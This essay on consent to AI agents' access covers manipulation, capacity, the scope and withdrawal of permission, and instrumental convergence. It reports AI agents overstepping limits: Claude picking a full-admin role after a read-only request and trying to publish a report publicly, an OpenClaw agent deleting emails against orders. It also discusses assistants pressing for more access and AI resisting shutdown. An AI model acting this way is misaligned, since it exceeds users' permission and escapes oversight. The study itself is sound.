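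Skill at persuasion therefore does not by itself make consent invalid. How the assistant chooses its arguments matters more. If it recommends connecting the mailbox because this is the best way to plan the trip, and would tell Helen if a few forwarded messages were enough, she can rely on it as she would on a good doctor. If it would argue just as hard for the mailbox when forwarded messages were enough, it is selling her something while appearing to advise her, and on Klenk's account it is manipulating her even if every sentence is true. Helen cannot tell from a single conversation which of these the assistant is doing, but the company can find out by giving it many tasks that need little access and counting how often it still argues for more.

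## Who is competent to grant access?

Even honest advice helps only someone who can weigh it. Helen's father, Arthur, is going to the same wedding and subscribes to the same assistant. He is 79 and has early Alzheimer's disease. The assistant asks him for a payment card with a 500-dollar limit, and he clicks Allow. A week later it offers to look after his money and asks for full control of his 300,000 dollars in savings, and he clicks Allow again. Both requests are accurate, and nobody is pressuring him. Each click counts as permission only if he had the capacity to make that decision.

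### The four abilities

Doctors usually judge capacity by four abilities, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, lists questions for testing each one, and they adapt easily to a grant of access:

| Ability | What a doctor might ask | What someone might ask Arthur |
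|---|---|---|
| Express a choice | Have you decided, and what is your decision? | Do you want the assistant to have this? |
| Understand | What did I tell you about the treatment, in your own words? | What will it be able to do with your money? |
| Appreciate | What do you believe will happen if you are not treated? | What could happen to your own savings? |
| Reason | What makes this option better than the other? | Why is this better than asking Helen to help? |

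A lack of appreciation is easy to miss because people can repeat facts without believing the facts apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet. She could tell her surgeons that they wanted to amputate because they feared she would otherwise die, but she kept talking about what she would do once her feet healed. Arthur would have a similar problem if he could explain that the assistant will control his savings but was sure that his late wife still checked every withdrawal. A user who could answer all these questions but never read the request has capacity but lacks understanding of what she agreed to.

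Doctors judge patients' capacity to consent poorly without help, according to Appelbaum. In one study, five doctors watched recorded assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict. In another, of 302 hospital patients, researchers estimated that as many as 48 percent could not consent to treatment, and the staff had noticed only about a quarter of those patients. Giving doctors the specific legal standards raised their agreement from 0.14 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The most widely used structured interview takes about 20 minutes and scores all four abilities, but the examiner still has to weigh the scores against other evidence.

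A company that sees only clicks would presumably notice few of the users who lack capacity. An assistant that talks to a user every day has better evidence, such as a question he asks five times in an hour. But screening every user would also do harm, because it would flag some people who have capacity. *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found incapacity for medical decisions in 2.8 percent of healthy elderly adults. Suppose a screening test were right for 90 percent of people with capacity and 90 percent of those without it. Among 1,000 healthy older users, it would catch about 25 of the 28 who lacked capacity and wrongly flag about 97 who had it. The assistant should therefore respond to a flag by talking with the user rather than locking the account.

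### One decision at one time

The UK's Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, defines capacity in relation to a particular matter at a particular time. A person lacks capacity if they cannot make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one. They cannot make it if they are unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision.

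SCIE, a British social care charity, explains that the UK Supreme Court settled the order of the questions in a capacity assessment in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021). An assessor asks first whether the person can make the decision with support, then whether he has an impairment, and last whether the impairment is why he cannot make the decision. An assessor who started with Arthur's diagnosis might never ask what he can do. The Mental Capacity Act also presumes capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity, so booking a bad hotel would not prove that Arthur lacks capacity.

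A person can be competent to make a decision even if he remembers the relevant information only briefly. Arthur may therefore be competent to give an agent his card even if he will have forgotten about it by dinner. But the relevant information includes the decision's reasonably foreseeable consequences, and one of these is that the agent keeps its access. If Arthur can't understand that he may forget about the access and never check on it, he is missing something important about the decision to give an agent access to his savings. The same gap hardly matters for a card with a 500-dollar limit.

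### Minors, mental illness and drink in contract law

Contract law uses cruder rules. In the United States, people can cancel most contracts they sign before turning eighteen, however mature they are when they sign, and they keep this right for a reasonable time after that birthday (SAALCK, *Capacity*, an online textbook chapter). English law makes exceptions for contracts that children need to be able to make. A child must pay for *necessaries*, meaning goods suited to the child's condition in life and actual requirements, and is also bound by a beneficial contract of employment (McKendrick, *Incapacity*). Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult without capacity must likewise pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services.

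According to USLegal, an adult who did not understand the nature and consequences of an agreement can also cancel it, but usually only after a court has heard evidence about her mental state. Some states instead consider whether she was able to judge whether to enter into it. Nolo notes that the tests can give different results for conditions such as bipolar disorder. Someone in a manic episode may understand that she is handing over her savings and still be unable to stop herself.

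Courts are less sympathetic to people who were drunk. Suppose Helen comes home drunk from the wedding, raises her card limit to 5,000 dollars and tells the assistant to book flights to Lisbon for her whole table. A court would usually hold her to the bookings. According to Nolo, she could cancel only if she was too drunk to understand what she was agreeing to and the sober party took advantage of that.

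This seems too harsh as an account of consent. If Helen did not know what she was doing, she did not give permission, whether or not anyone exploited her. A company that could not have noticed may have an excuse. But a company has little excuse if its assistant had just read six incoherent messages from her, since the assistant could have asked again in the morning.

### The sliding scale

Arthur may well be competent to give the assistant access to the card but not to the savings. One reason is that the savings are harder to think about. Another is that a riskier decision demands more capacity, as Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1989). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, society assesses capacity in order to balance people's freedom against their welfare, so it makes sense to set the threshold higher when a mistake would do more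 harm.

Suppose the assistant uses identical screens to ask Arthur for the same power over two bank accounts, one holding 500 dollars and the other 300,000. The requests are equally easy to understand, but the second carries more risk, so on the sliding scale he could be competent to grant only the first.

Fogal and Schwan think this confuses two questions. They imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, with equally severe paranoia and mania, who both refuse to have an infected toe amputated. Another infection would probably kill Hansel, who has other illnesses, but doctors could treat one in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan agree that doctors should respect only Gretel's refusal. But the two patients reason equally well, so Hansel's decision is no less his own. In their view, doctors who say he "lacks capacity" are overruling him for his own good without admitting it.

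They are probably right about Hansel, and a bank that blocks Arthur's transfer should also be open about its reasons. But the sliding scale is easier to defend when it is applied to a company that wants access. Hansel's doctors would be cutting off his toe against his will, while the company only has to leave Arthur's savings alone if his consent isn't valid.

Under this scale, a patient can be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it, because refusing is riskier. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert object that the point of finding someone competent is to let him decide either way. A patient's abilities also don't change with the stakes. The encyclopedia compares a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, whether a failure would spoil her breakfast or lose her a place at chef school. Defenders of the scale can accept both points and still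 think it fair to demand a lower chance of error when errors are worse.

With access, the asymmetry is usually reversed. Arthur may be competent to refuse access but not to grant it, because refusing leaves his savings where they are. This is much less troubling than the medical asymmetry because nobody forces anything on him. The medical asymmetry could return if he relied on the assistant to pay for his heating, since the company might then argue that he was not competent to refuse the access needed to do so. Even if that were true, the company would need permission from someone entitled to decide for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes that a patient's refusal of bodily treatment often counts even when the patient could not have validly consented to it.

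### Children

Helen's niece is fifteen and wants an assistant to sort her email and buy her bus tickets. Most people her age could explain what a card with a 20-dollar limit lets an agent do, so she can probably permit that herself. A parent should probably also agree to the email access, because a fifteen-year-old may find it hard to imagine which messages will matter to her at thirty, and her right to cancel contracts protects her money better than it protects her privacy.

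Companion chatbots raise more doubt about appreciation. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) cites research in which children regarded robots as friends and told them secrets they would not have told an adult. A girl may know that a company receives her photos and still feel that she is showing them to a friend.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with laws regulating these products by September 2026. That month California adopted a second such law, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess the risk of financial harm to them before releasing a chatbot, and must turn off its lasting memory of conversations by default, according to Eichen and Leong (2026)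 in *Adam's Law*.

New York's youth AI chatbot safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. It bars twelve kinds of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists the features from the bill, including flattery, claims to a personal relationship and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Until the attorney general issues rules, a company may take a user's word about her age only if she says she is a minor.

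These laws ban some of the methods a chatbot might use to get a child's permission but, like the EU's ban on manipulation, do not determine whether a particular grant is valid. They may also apply to agents, because neither the California nor the New York definition is limited to products sold as companions. New York also bars a covered chatbot from using personal matters it learned about in an earlier session, which would make it hard for an assistant under that rule to manage a teenager's mailbox.

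### Adults with cognitive impairment

Developers already build agents for people like Arthur. *AI-Care* (2026) describes an assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that manages calendars, reminders and to-do lists through conversation, because they can struggle with menus that have many steps. Agents that handle money are still unusual. *From Information to Delegation* (2026), a study of how people use conversational AI for financial decisions, found that it often shapes consumers' judgement but rarely carries out a decision. For now, someone with dementia may be more likely to move his money on a chatbot's advice than to give it access to his account, and rules about valid grants do not protect him from that.

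A diagnosis is a poor guide to who needs protection. In the meta-analysis that Fogal and Schwan cite, 20 percent of patients with mild cognitive impairment lacked the capacity to make medical decisions. If the figure is similar for financial decisions, a company that turned away everyone with that diagnosis would exclude four competent people for each one it protected. Appelbaum reports that more than half of patients with mild to moderate dementia may have impaired capacity, and that all patients with more severe dementia lack it.

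*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) therefore recommends assessing capacity for each decision at the time it is made, and asking questions in consistent wording, with few choices and enough time to respond. The assistant could ask Arthur for the card on a good morning, in two sentences. Someone should properly assess his capacity before the assistant takes control of his savings. If he lacks capacity, a person with legal authority over his money, such as someone he appointed while he was well, must make the decision in his best interests.

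### Knowing less than the machine

Arthur's difficulty comes from an illness. A broader claim is that ordinary adults also lack capacity when dealing with a system that knows far more than they do. Berzuk and colleagues come close to saying this about social robots, which may leave users "unable to make a meaningful decision no matter how informed they are". They imagine a sales robot that reads a customer's face with high-speed cameras while analyzing her whole public record on social networks. In one experiment they cite, people helped a robot for nearly 30 percent longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background.

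These findings are about influence, which is relevant to whether a choice is voluntary. Berzuk and colleagues also argue that physical robots affect people more strongly than on-screen characters do, so the evidence applies less to an assistant that works in a mailbox.

Patients know far less than their surgeons, and Plato thought the sick should therefore submit to the physician. Modern medicine instead lets a patient overrule any number of experts. Some philosophers think the knowledge gap is a reason for this veto, because without it patients would be under their doctors' arbitrary control. Helen can likewise give valid consent without the company's expertise. Under the Mental Capacity Act, lack of expertise doesn't count as lack of capacity, which requires an impairment of the mind or brain.

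If no adult can follow a request for access, it is better to call the request bad than to call the adults incompetent, and the company has to narrow it. This doesn't depend only on where the law happens to draw the line on capacity. When a patient lacks capacity, someone more able decides for her. But if people lack capacity because they know less than the system, no other person is more able, and the one best qualified to decide about the system's access would be the system itself.

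A weaker version of the claim is correct. Fogal and Schwan distinguish a general ability from a specific one, which also requires a decent opportunity to use the ability. A sleeping cellist has the general ability to play the cello but not the specific one. Helen is generally able to judge a request for her savings, but perhaps not at midnight with a ten-second countdown on the screen. She still has the general ability, and the company can give her the opportunity to use it by removing the countdown.

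### Can an AI adviser supply what is missing?

*Supported decision-making* means helping a person to decide instead of deciding for him. The Mental Capacity Act requires "all practicable steps" to help him before anyone treats him as unable to decide. Its explanatory notes give the example of an expert who helps him express his views. Appelbaum suggests bringing in a trusted adviser when fear or anxiety interferes with the decision.

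An AI adviser could be very good at explaining the savings request to Arthur in short sentences, as often as he liked. It could also give Helen expertise she lacks, by comparing the company's terms with a rival's or spotting that the assistant is requesting more than it needs. But Arthur still has to appreciate what the request means for him and reason about it himself. If he agrees only because the adviser told him to, and cannot give any reason of his own, the adviser has made the decision. He might still be able to make a simpler decision, such as which of his children he trusts with his money.

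If the adviser is also the requester, it has an obvious conflict of interest, because the assistant that writes and explains the request would also judge whether Arthur had understood it. A similar conflict is accepted in medicine, where a surgeon may recommend an operation, explain it and be paid for it. Appelbaum even thinks that treating physicians can have an advantage in assessing competence, because they know the patient. But other doctors and the courts can check a surgeon's judgement, whereas people outside the company might never see how the assistant reached its own. The company would also benefit if the assistant readily judged customers competent when they said yes but doubted their competence when they said no.

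This hardly matters for the 500-dollar card, because the limit protects Arthur whatever the assistant concludes. For the savings, someone who gains nothing if he agrees should do the explaining and the assessing. A second AI might be able to do the explaining if Arthur or Helen chose it and another company ran it, although two products built on the same model could overlook the same things.

Arthur can also ask his daughter, but many people in his position have nobody to ask. According to *AI-Care*, at least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia live alone. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* warns against filling that gap by automating ever more consequential decisions, and calls for a professional service to help instead. Where no such service exists, the assistant should keep to small spending limits and not touch the savings.

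## How far does a grant reach, and how does it end?

Most grants of permission have no limit as exact as a 500-dollar cap on spending. Suppose Helen is going to a wedding and connects her mailbox to an AI assistant "to plan the trip", and her consent is valid. The assistant opens her booking confirmations, then her sister's letter about the divorce, because the sister is also going to the wedding and might want to share a room. Helen had only bookings in mind, but she never said so. Whether she permitted the assistant to open the letter depends on the *scope* of her grant, meaning the acts, purposes and times it covers.

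### Intention, communication or evidence

The most natural answer is that Helen permits whatever she intends to permit. The reason, as Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, is that people gain little from controlling whether they consent unless they also control what they consent to. This answer fits the view, defended by Alexander, Hurd and Westen in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, that consent is a mental attitude. On this account the company wrongs Helen by opening the letter, though it may have an excuse.

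A second account adds that the other party must understand the person giving permission. Helen's grant then covers only what she means to permit and the company correctly understands her to be permitting, so it doesn't cover the letter either.

In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defends a third account, which replaces his earlier thesis that people waive the rights they intend to waive. He changed his view partly because people make mistakes. In Woodard's example, someone lends a friend her summer home and says "Please, bring your dog!", thinking the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The friend may surely bring the dog, even if the homeowner privately wanted no Labradors. Likewise, if Helen confuses her blue card with another and tells the assistant to use the blue one, the company may charge it.

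Under Dougherty's *Due Diligence Principle*, an act is within the scope of someone's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant to cover it. This must be true of both the evidence already available and what the other party would learn by making the enquiries it owes her. Conventions, past dealings and knowledge of the person all count as evidence, which must be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm. Little suggests that Helen meant to include private letters, and the assistant could settle the matter by asking her, so opening the letter is outside the scope of her grant.

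Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty's principle merges two wrongs. He imagines agreeing to let someone use his back yard just as a passing train drowns out his words. On his view, he has consented, and a person who uses the yard without checking is careless but does not violate his property rights. On Dougherty's principle, that person acts without consent. Ichikawa also describes a foreign-trained doctor in a xenophobic area. The principle seems to require the doctor to find out whether each patient objects to foreign degrees. If the doctor doesn't, the treatment seems to count as assault, even for patients who don't mind.

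Ichikawa seems right about the doctor, and a company with a million subscribers can't investigate each one's possible prejudices about its staff either. Dougherty's principle works better when the doubt is about the act itself and asking takes one sentence. Woodard adds that people who disagree about scope will probably also disagree about what the evidence supports. With software, though, there is usually a written record of the request, drafted by the company. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and the same rule would be fair here.

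Manson's chapter *The Scope of Consent* (2018), which shares its title with Dougherty's book, explains how a few words can set fairly precise limits. A customer who asks a shopkeeper for five red apples doesn't need to add that she wants real apples, that she wants them today, or that she doesn't want them thrown at her. Shared background knowledge supplies the rest, and people should point out any unusual limits they want. This background knowledge also supplies time limits. If someone agrees to a kiss and the other person leaves and comes back twenty years later, that consent hardly covers a kiss now. Similarly, Helen's permission to read mail for the trip ends with the trip, even if the access token still works a year later.

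### Paper bags and locked briefcases

American courts decide the scope of consent to a police search by asking what "the typical reasonable person" would have understood from the exchange between the officer and the suspect. The phrase comes from the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991).

A Florida officer overheard Enio Jimeno apparently arranging a drug deal over a public telephone. He followed Jimeno's car, stopped it for a traffic offence, said he suspected it contained narcotics and asked to search it. Jimeno agreed. The officer found a kilogram of cocaine in a folded paper bag on the floor. The Florida courts excluded the cocaine because Jimeno had not specifically agreed to let the officer open the bag.

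The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this. Jimeno had set no limits and knew what the officer was looking for, and reasonable people know that drugs are usually in some kind of container. Police therefore didn't need to ask again before opening each container. But the Court thought it very likely unreasonable to infer that someone who lets police search his trunk has also agreed to let them break open a locked briefcase inside it.

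Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that people expect more privacy in a closed container than in a car. He pointed out that couriers also hide drugs on their bodies, yet nobody would say that a driver who agrees to a car search has agreed to a body search. He added that the police could easily have asked for permission to search the car and any containers in it.

The Court's test would let the assistant search the whole mailbox for bookings and open messages that look like confirmations. Marshall's argument shows why the assistant should not go much further. Almost any private letter might mention something useful for a trip, just as drugs might be almost anywhere, so usefulness alone can't determine the scope of the permission. The company could also do as he suggested and ask about private letters at the start.

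Permission can also have limits on "time, duration, area, or intensity", according to a standard treatise quoted by a Florida District Court of Appeal (2011). An assistant could stay within the right folder and still exceed its permission by copying every message in it.

### When the key opens more than the task needs

Computer systems usually define permissions by what an account can do, but people define them by what they want done. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, which would let its holder look at charges. Claude instead chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, which typically lets its holder delete data, start servers and give other people access. An automated reviewer detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

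All three accounts of scope agree here, because the request was explicitly for "read-only" access. If the role had gone through, its holder would have had the *power* to delete the company's data but not permission to do so. In another incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Both actions had roughly the same purpose, to share the report, but permission to share something with colleagues does not cover making it public.

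Standing permissions widen the gap between power and permission. Anthropic's figures concern people who use Claude Code by typing commands, and who can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, which control the computer directly. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that amounted to nearly the same thing.
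- 62 percent had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users are programmers, and some may bypass the checks only on isolated machines where little can go wrong, so the figures are weak evidence about people like Helen.

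The 43 percent had allowed programs such as Python. This permission is broader than it sounds, because Python can run any code the agent writes, including code that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" while Claude is running tests has probably agreed to more tests. The click removes later prompts, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to everything Python can do. When users switch to auto mode, Anthropic sets such broad rules aside so that its reviewer can check the commands. Users lose nothing they had a right to, because permission to act does not oblige anyone to act.

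### Broad consent and dynamic consent

Medical researchers face a similar problem with biobanks, because many of the studies that will use the samples do not exist yet. One solution is *broad consent*, in which donors agree once to a general category of future research. Manson thinks this can be perfectly good consent, because all consent covers details that nobody knows in advance. Someone who lends her car, for example, does not know every turn the driver will take. He calls such permission "open-but-bounded". A donor who agrees to research has not agreed to the sale of her data, or to its use by police or insurers. Manson treats whether her consent is *informed* as a separate question, which depends on how much specific information the researchers owe her.

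The alternative is *dynamic consent*, in which donors use a website or app to see what researchers are doing with their samples, decide about new studies as they arise, and change earlier choices. Some versions let donors choose how often researchers ask them, so a donor can give broad consent through the same system.

Broad consent suits an agent because nobody can list its steps beforehand. Dynamic consent also works, since the agent is already talking to its user and can ask when something changes. But an agent could ask far more often than a biobank does, which would bring back reflexive clicking.

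Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant shows another weakness of deciding later. Every time the assistant tried to read private information, it was going beyond its assigned tasks. A "never" rule would have blocked all of these attempts without any loss to the user. Yet 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for private information, and they approved 32 of the 46 requests that followed. Keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible because they did not know which requests would come.

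Combining the two kinds of consent would probably work better than using either alone. Helen could give broad permission for the trip, with a spending limit and an end date, and the assistant could ask only before taking a new kind of action, such as sending a document to a new recipient. Yan suggests something similar for standing rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could propose a rule for that person alone and ask the user to confirm it.

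### Is a predicted yes consent?

Software could reduce the number of questions further by predicting the answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans for an online study and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as travel, shopping and banking. They could share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not need.

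The researchers then built a predictor. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, some facts about her, and recommendations based on how similar people had answered. The main results were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all requests tested | 85.1% |
| Accuracy when the predictor was most confident (25.9% of requests) | 94.4% |
| Accuracy without the person's earlier decisions | 66.9% |
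| Refusals that the predictor wrongly turned into permission | 15.2% |
| Accuracy on payment details | 59.1% |

About 69 percent of the answers in the test were yes, so software that always answered yes would have been more accurate than the predictor with no history to work from. For payment details, the predictor usually refused even when people would have agreed, so most of its mistakes there were cautious.

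The bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave less than half the time on average. Otherwise, they asked the assistant to check with them again, and a predicted yes would override that request. The predictor also learns people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the task required the data the assistant asked for, they shared it 78 percent of the time.

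Even a perfect prediction would not by itself be consent. Dougherty imagines an anarchist who is willing to let other people use his property but has never told anyone. Someone who breaks into his car for a joyride still acts without his consent. Philosophers who think consent is purely mental might disagree about the anarchist, because he is in fact willing. But Helen has no attitude towards a request she has never heard of. A prediction shows only what she *would* say, and the company can usually ask her instead.

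Predictions still have two legitimate uses. First, they can help the assistant interpret a grant that Helen has actually made. If she says "sort out the hotel" and has always chosen refundable rooms, the assistant has good evidence that she means a refundable one. Second, Helen can authorize the predictor itself, on the same conditions as an automated reviewer.

### Taking permission back

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. Before people consent, companies must tell them about this right, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If Helen connected her mailbox with one click, the company can't make her telephone an office to disconnect it. Her withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing based on her consent unlawful.

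What happens in practice depends on what she gave the agent:

| What Helen gave | How she takes it back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A delegated access token | Cancel it with the mail provider | Copied messages; sometimes brief access until a short-lived token expires |
| A saved password | Change it and sign out every device | Changes made earlier, such as a rule that forwards her mail |
| A payment card | Freeze or cancel it | Purchases, and charges already under way |
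| A key to a cloud account | Delete the key | Servers that are still running and costing money |

Jenkins and colleagues warn that when a user revokes consent halfway through a task, another agent may carry on as if it still applied. Helen may also need to tell her bank that she has withdrawn the assistant's permission. Under Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, a payment generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or login to whoever made it, unless she has told the bank that they no longer have permission. If Helen tells only the assistant, she could be left with the loss.

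Morally, withdrawal does not depend on whether the other party understands it. Dougherty imagines a department chair who ends meetings with a phrase meant to withdraw permission to be in the office. As a prank, colleagues tell a new researcher that the phrase means he may stay. Dougherty says the chair has still withdrawn permission. Ichikawa finds the example artificial but agrees with the conclusion. When Helen says "stop", her permission therefore ends even if the assistant fails to register the word. The researcher has an excuse because his colleagues misled him. A company has a much weaker excuse if it sold an agent that could not reliably receive the message.

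In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that she had connected to her main inbox after weeks of trying it on a low-stakes test inbox. She had told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

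The likely cause was *context compaction*, in which an agent on a long task compresses the earlier part of its record to make room for more. Yue thought that the size of her real inbox triggered this and that the agent lost her instruction in the process, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent later apologized and promised that it would not happen again, IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports.

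The deletions were outside the scope of her permission from the start, so she should not have needed to withdraw anything. She had given the agent the power to delete mail and relied on a sentence in its memory to limit how it used that power. A connection that could not delete mail would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost that sentence. When an agent needs a dangerous power, its user needs a way to cut off its access from anywhere, without its cooperation.

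### Void, voidable and approved afterwards

A valid grant ends when the giver withdraws it. A grant obtained by a serious lie or threat was never valid, though contract law often treats the resulting agreement as voidable, which means it stands until the victim cancels it. Manson concludes that coerced consent permits nothing. He compares it to a forged theatre ticket, which names a particular show but doesn't entitle anyone to see it.

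Whether permission is void or only voidable matters most to outsiders. American sales law generally lets an innocent buyer keep goods that the seller got through a voidable sale, but not goods that the seller stole. Suppose the assistant threatens Helen into raising her spending limit and then rents a villa for the weekend. Between Helen and the company, her permission should count as void. But the villa's owner knew nothing about the threat and may have turned other guests away, so it would be reasonable to let the owner keep the rent and make the company repay Helen.

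Helen might also decide to keep the villa. *Ratification* means approving an act after someone has done it without authority. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, it gives the act the same legal effect as if she had authorized it beforehand. She must know the material facts, and she must accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the villa and refuse to pay for it. A party that obtains ratification by deception can't rely on it. If she ratifies only to avoid a loss, that doesn't prevent her from bringing claims against the agent. For example, if the assistant books a 650-dollar room with permission to spend only 500, and Helen keeps it because every other hotel is full, she can still ask the company for the extra 150 dollars.

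Ratification works less well for access to private information. If Helen learns in July that the assistant read her sister's letter in June, and says she doesn't mind, she may be forgiving the company or giving up her right to complain. But this doesn't make the June reading permissible, because on Dougherty's principle a person must consent at or before the time of the act. An agent that asks for permission after acting can therefore get forgiveness at most, and it should say plainly that it has already acted.

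Silence is weaker still. In contract law, people can lose the right to cancel by waiting too long after they discover the truth, or by acting as though the agreement still stands. This rule protects businesses that need to know whether a sale is final. It would be unfair to apply it to Helen's mailbox just because she used the assistant for another week while she moved her bookings elsewhere.

### What anyone can restore

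Money is the easiest thing to give back. The company can reimburse Helen even if the train ticket is non-refundable. Restoring control of an account takes more work, because someone has to find every password the agent saw, every forwarding rule it set and every new key it created.

Copied data is harder to deal with. When people withdraw consent, the GDPR generally lets them demand erasure if the company has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The company must also tell anyone it passed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Jenkins and colleagues note that an agent's memories may be hard to separate from the information it needs to keep working. Regulators can sometimes make a company delete what it has built from the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the photos of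 people who had deactivated their accounts, along with models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos.

If the assistant sends the sister's letter to a cousin who reads it, deleting every copy will not restore the sister's privacy, because no order can make the cousin forget it. On Dougherty's account, the evidence of permission must be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm, and irreversible harm is a good reason to raise the standard. An assistant might therefore reasonably guess that Helen would approve a refundable 50-dollar booking, but it should ask before it shows anyone her mail.

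## Does valid consent make an AI's gain in access legitimate?

Suppose Helen's assistant always asks before doing anything new, tells her the truth and accepts her refusals. In a few years it could be reading all her mail, planning her weeks and managing her savings, and she would have agreed to each step. Millions of other people might give their own assistants the same access. If each of these permissions is valid, it is not obvious what anyone could object to.

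### Why different goals lead to the same request

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the reason to expect AI systems to keep asking for more access. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevent it, because both help with almost any goal. He argued that without special precautions, even a robot designed only to play chess would resist being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, including getting more resources, because these aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

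Suppose the assistant can choose among a hundred plans for Helen's trip. With access to her whole mailbox, it can still choose any of those plans, as well as new ones that use what it finds in her letters. The best plan in this larger set is at least as good as the best of the original hundred, whatever the assistant counts as good. This assumes that the access itself has no drawbacks and that nobody reacts badly to it. An agent designed to hold as little access as possible would count the access itself as a drawback.

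Helen therefore learns little about an assistant's goals from a request for more access. An assistant whose only goal is to find her a good hotel has a reason to ask for access to her mailbox, and so does one whose goal is to run her life. The thesis also doesn't imply that an agent will prefer theft to other methods. For an agent that people trust, asking is usually easier and provokes less resistance.

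### Consent as a dividing line

Seeking resources can be harmless, as when charities ask for donations or new companies ask for investment. One proposal is that valid consent separates this ordinary kind of resource-seeking from the kind that disempowers people. An AI system's gain would be legitimate if and only if everyone entitled to give the resource validly permitted it. The proposal is attractive because people can apply it without knowing the system's goals, as long as they know how it got the access.

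Judging a gain in access by whether there was valid consent gives sensible answers in simple cases. Suppose Helen refuses to share her calendar, and the assistant reconstructs it from the appointment reminders in her mailbox. She gave it access to her mail, but her refusal is strong evidence that she didn't mean to permit this use, so the gain is illegitimate. Or suppose the company tells her, truthfully, that calendar access will prevent clashes, but doesn't tell her that it will also use the calendar to work out when she is desperate enough to pay more. If the company had reason to think that knowing this would change her answer, her consent is invalid under most tests for deception, and so is the company's claim to the calendar.

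A real gift to an AI system is harder to classify. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own account on the social network X, created by Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, a gift that Walker's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (2024) dates to July 9, 2024. Andreessen had first asked what it needed. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot listed a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security in case it became less able to earn money. It also listed a plan to launch a cryptocurrency token. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and asked for its Bitcoin address.

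This looks like what the thesis predicts, and the bot achieved it by asking politely. Andreessen was also very well placed to consent, since he is a technology investor, had asked what the money was for, and could easily afford to lose it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) confirm the gift in *Truth Terminal*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z. According to their summary, the money sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, but the bot had mentioned that plan before Andreessen paid.

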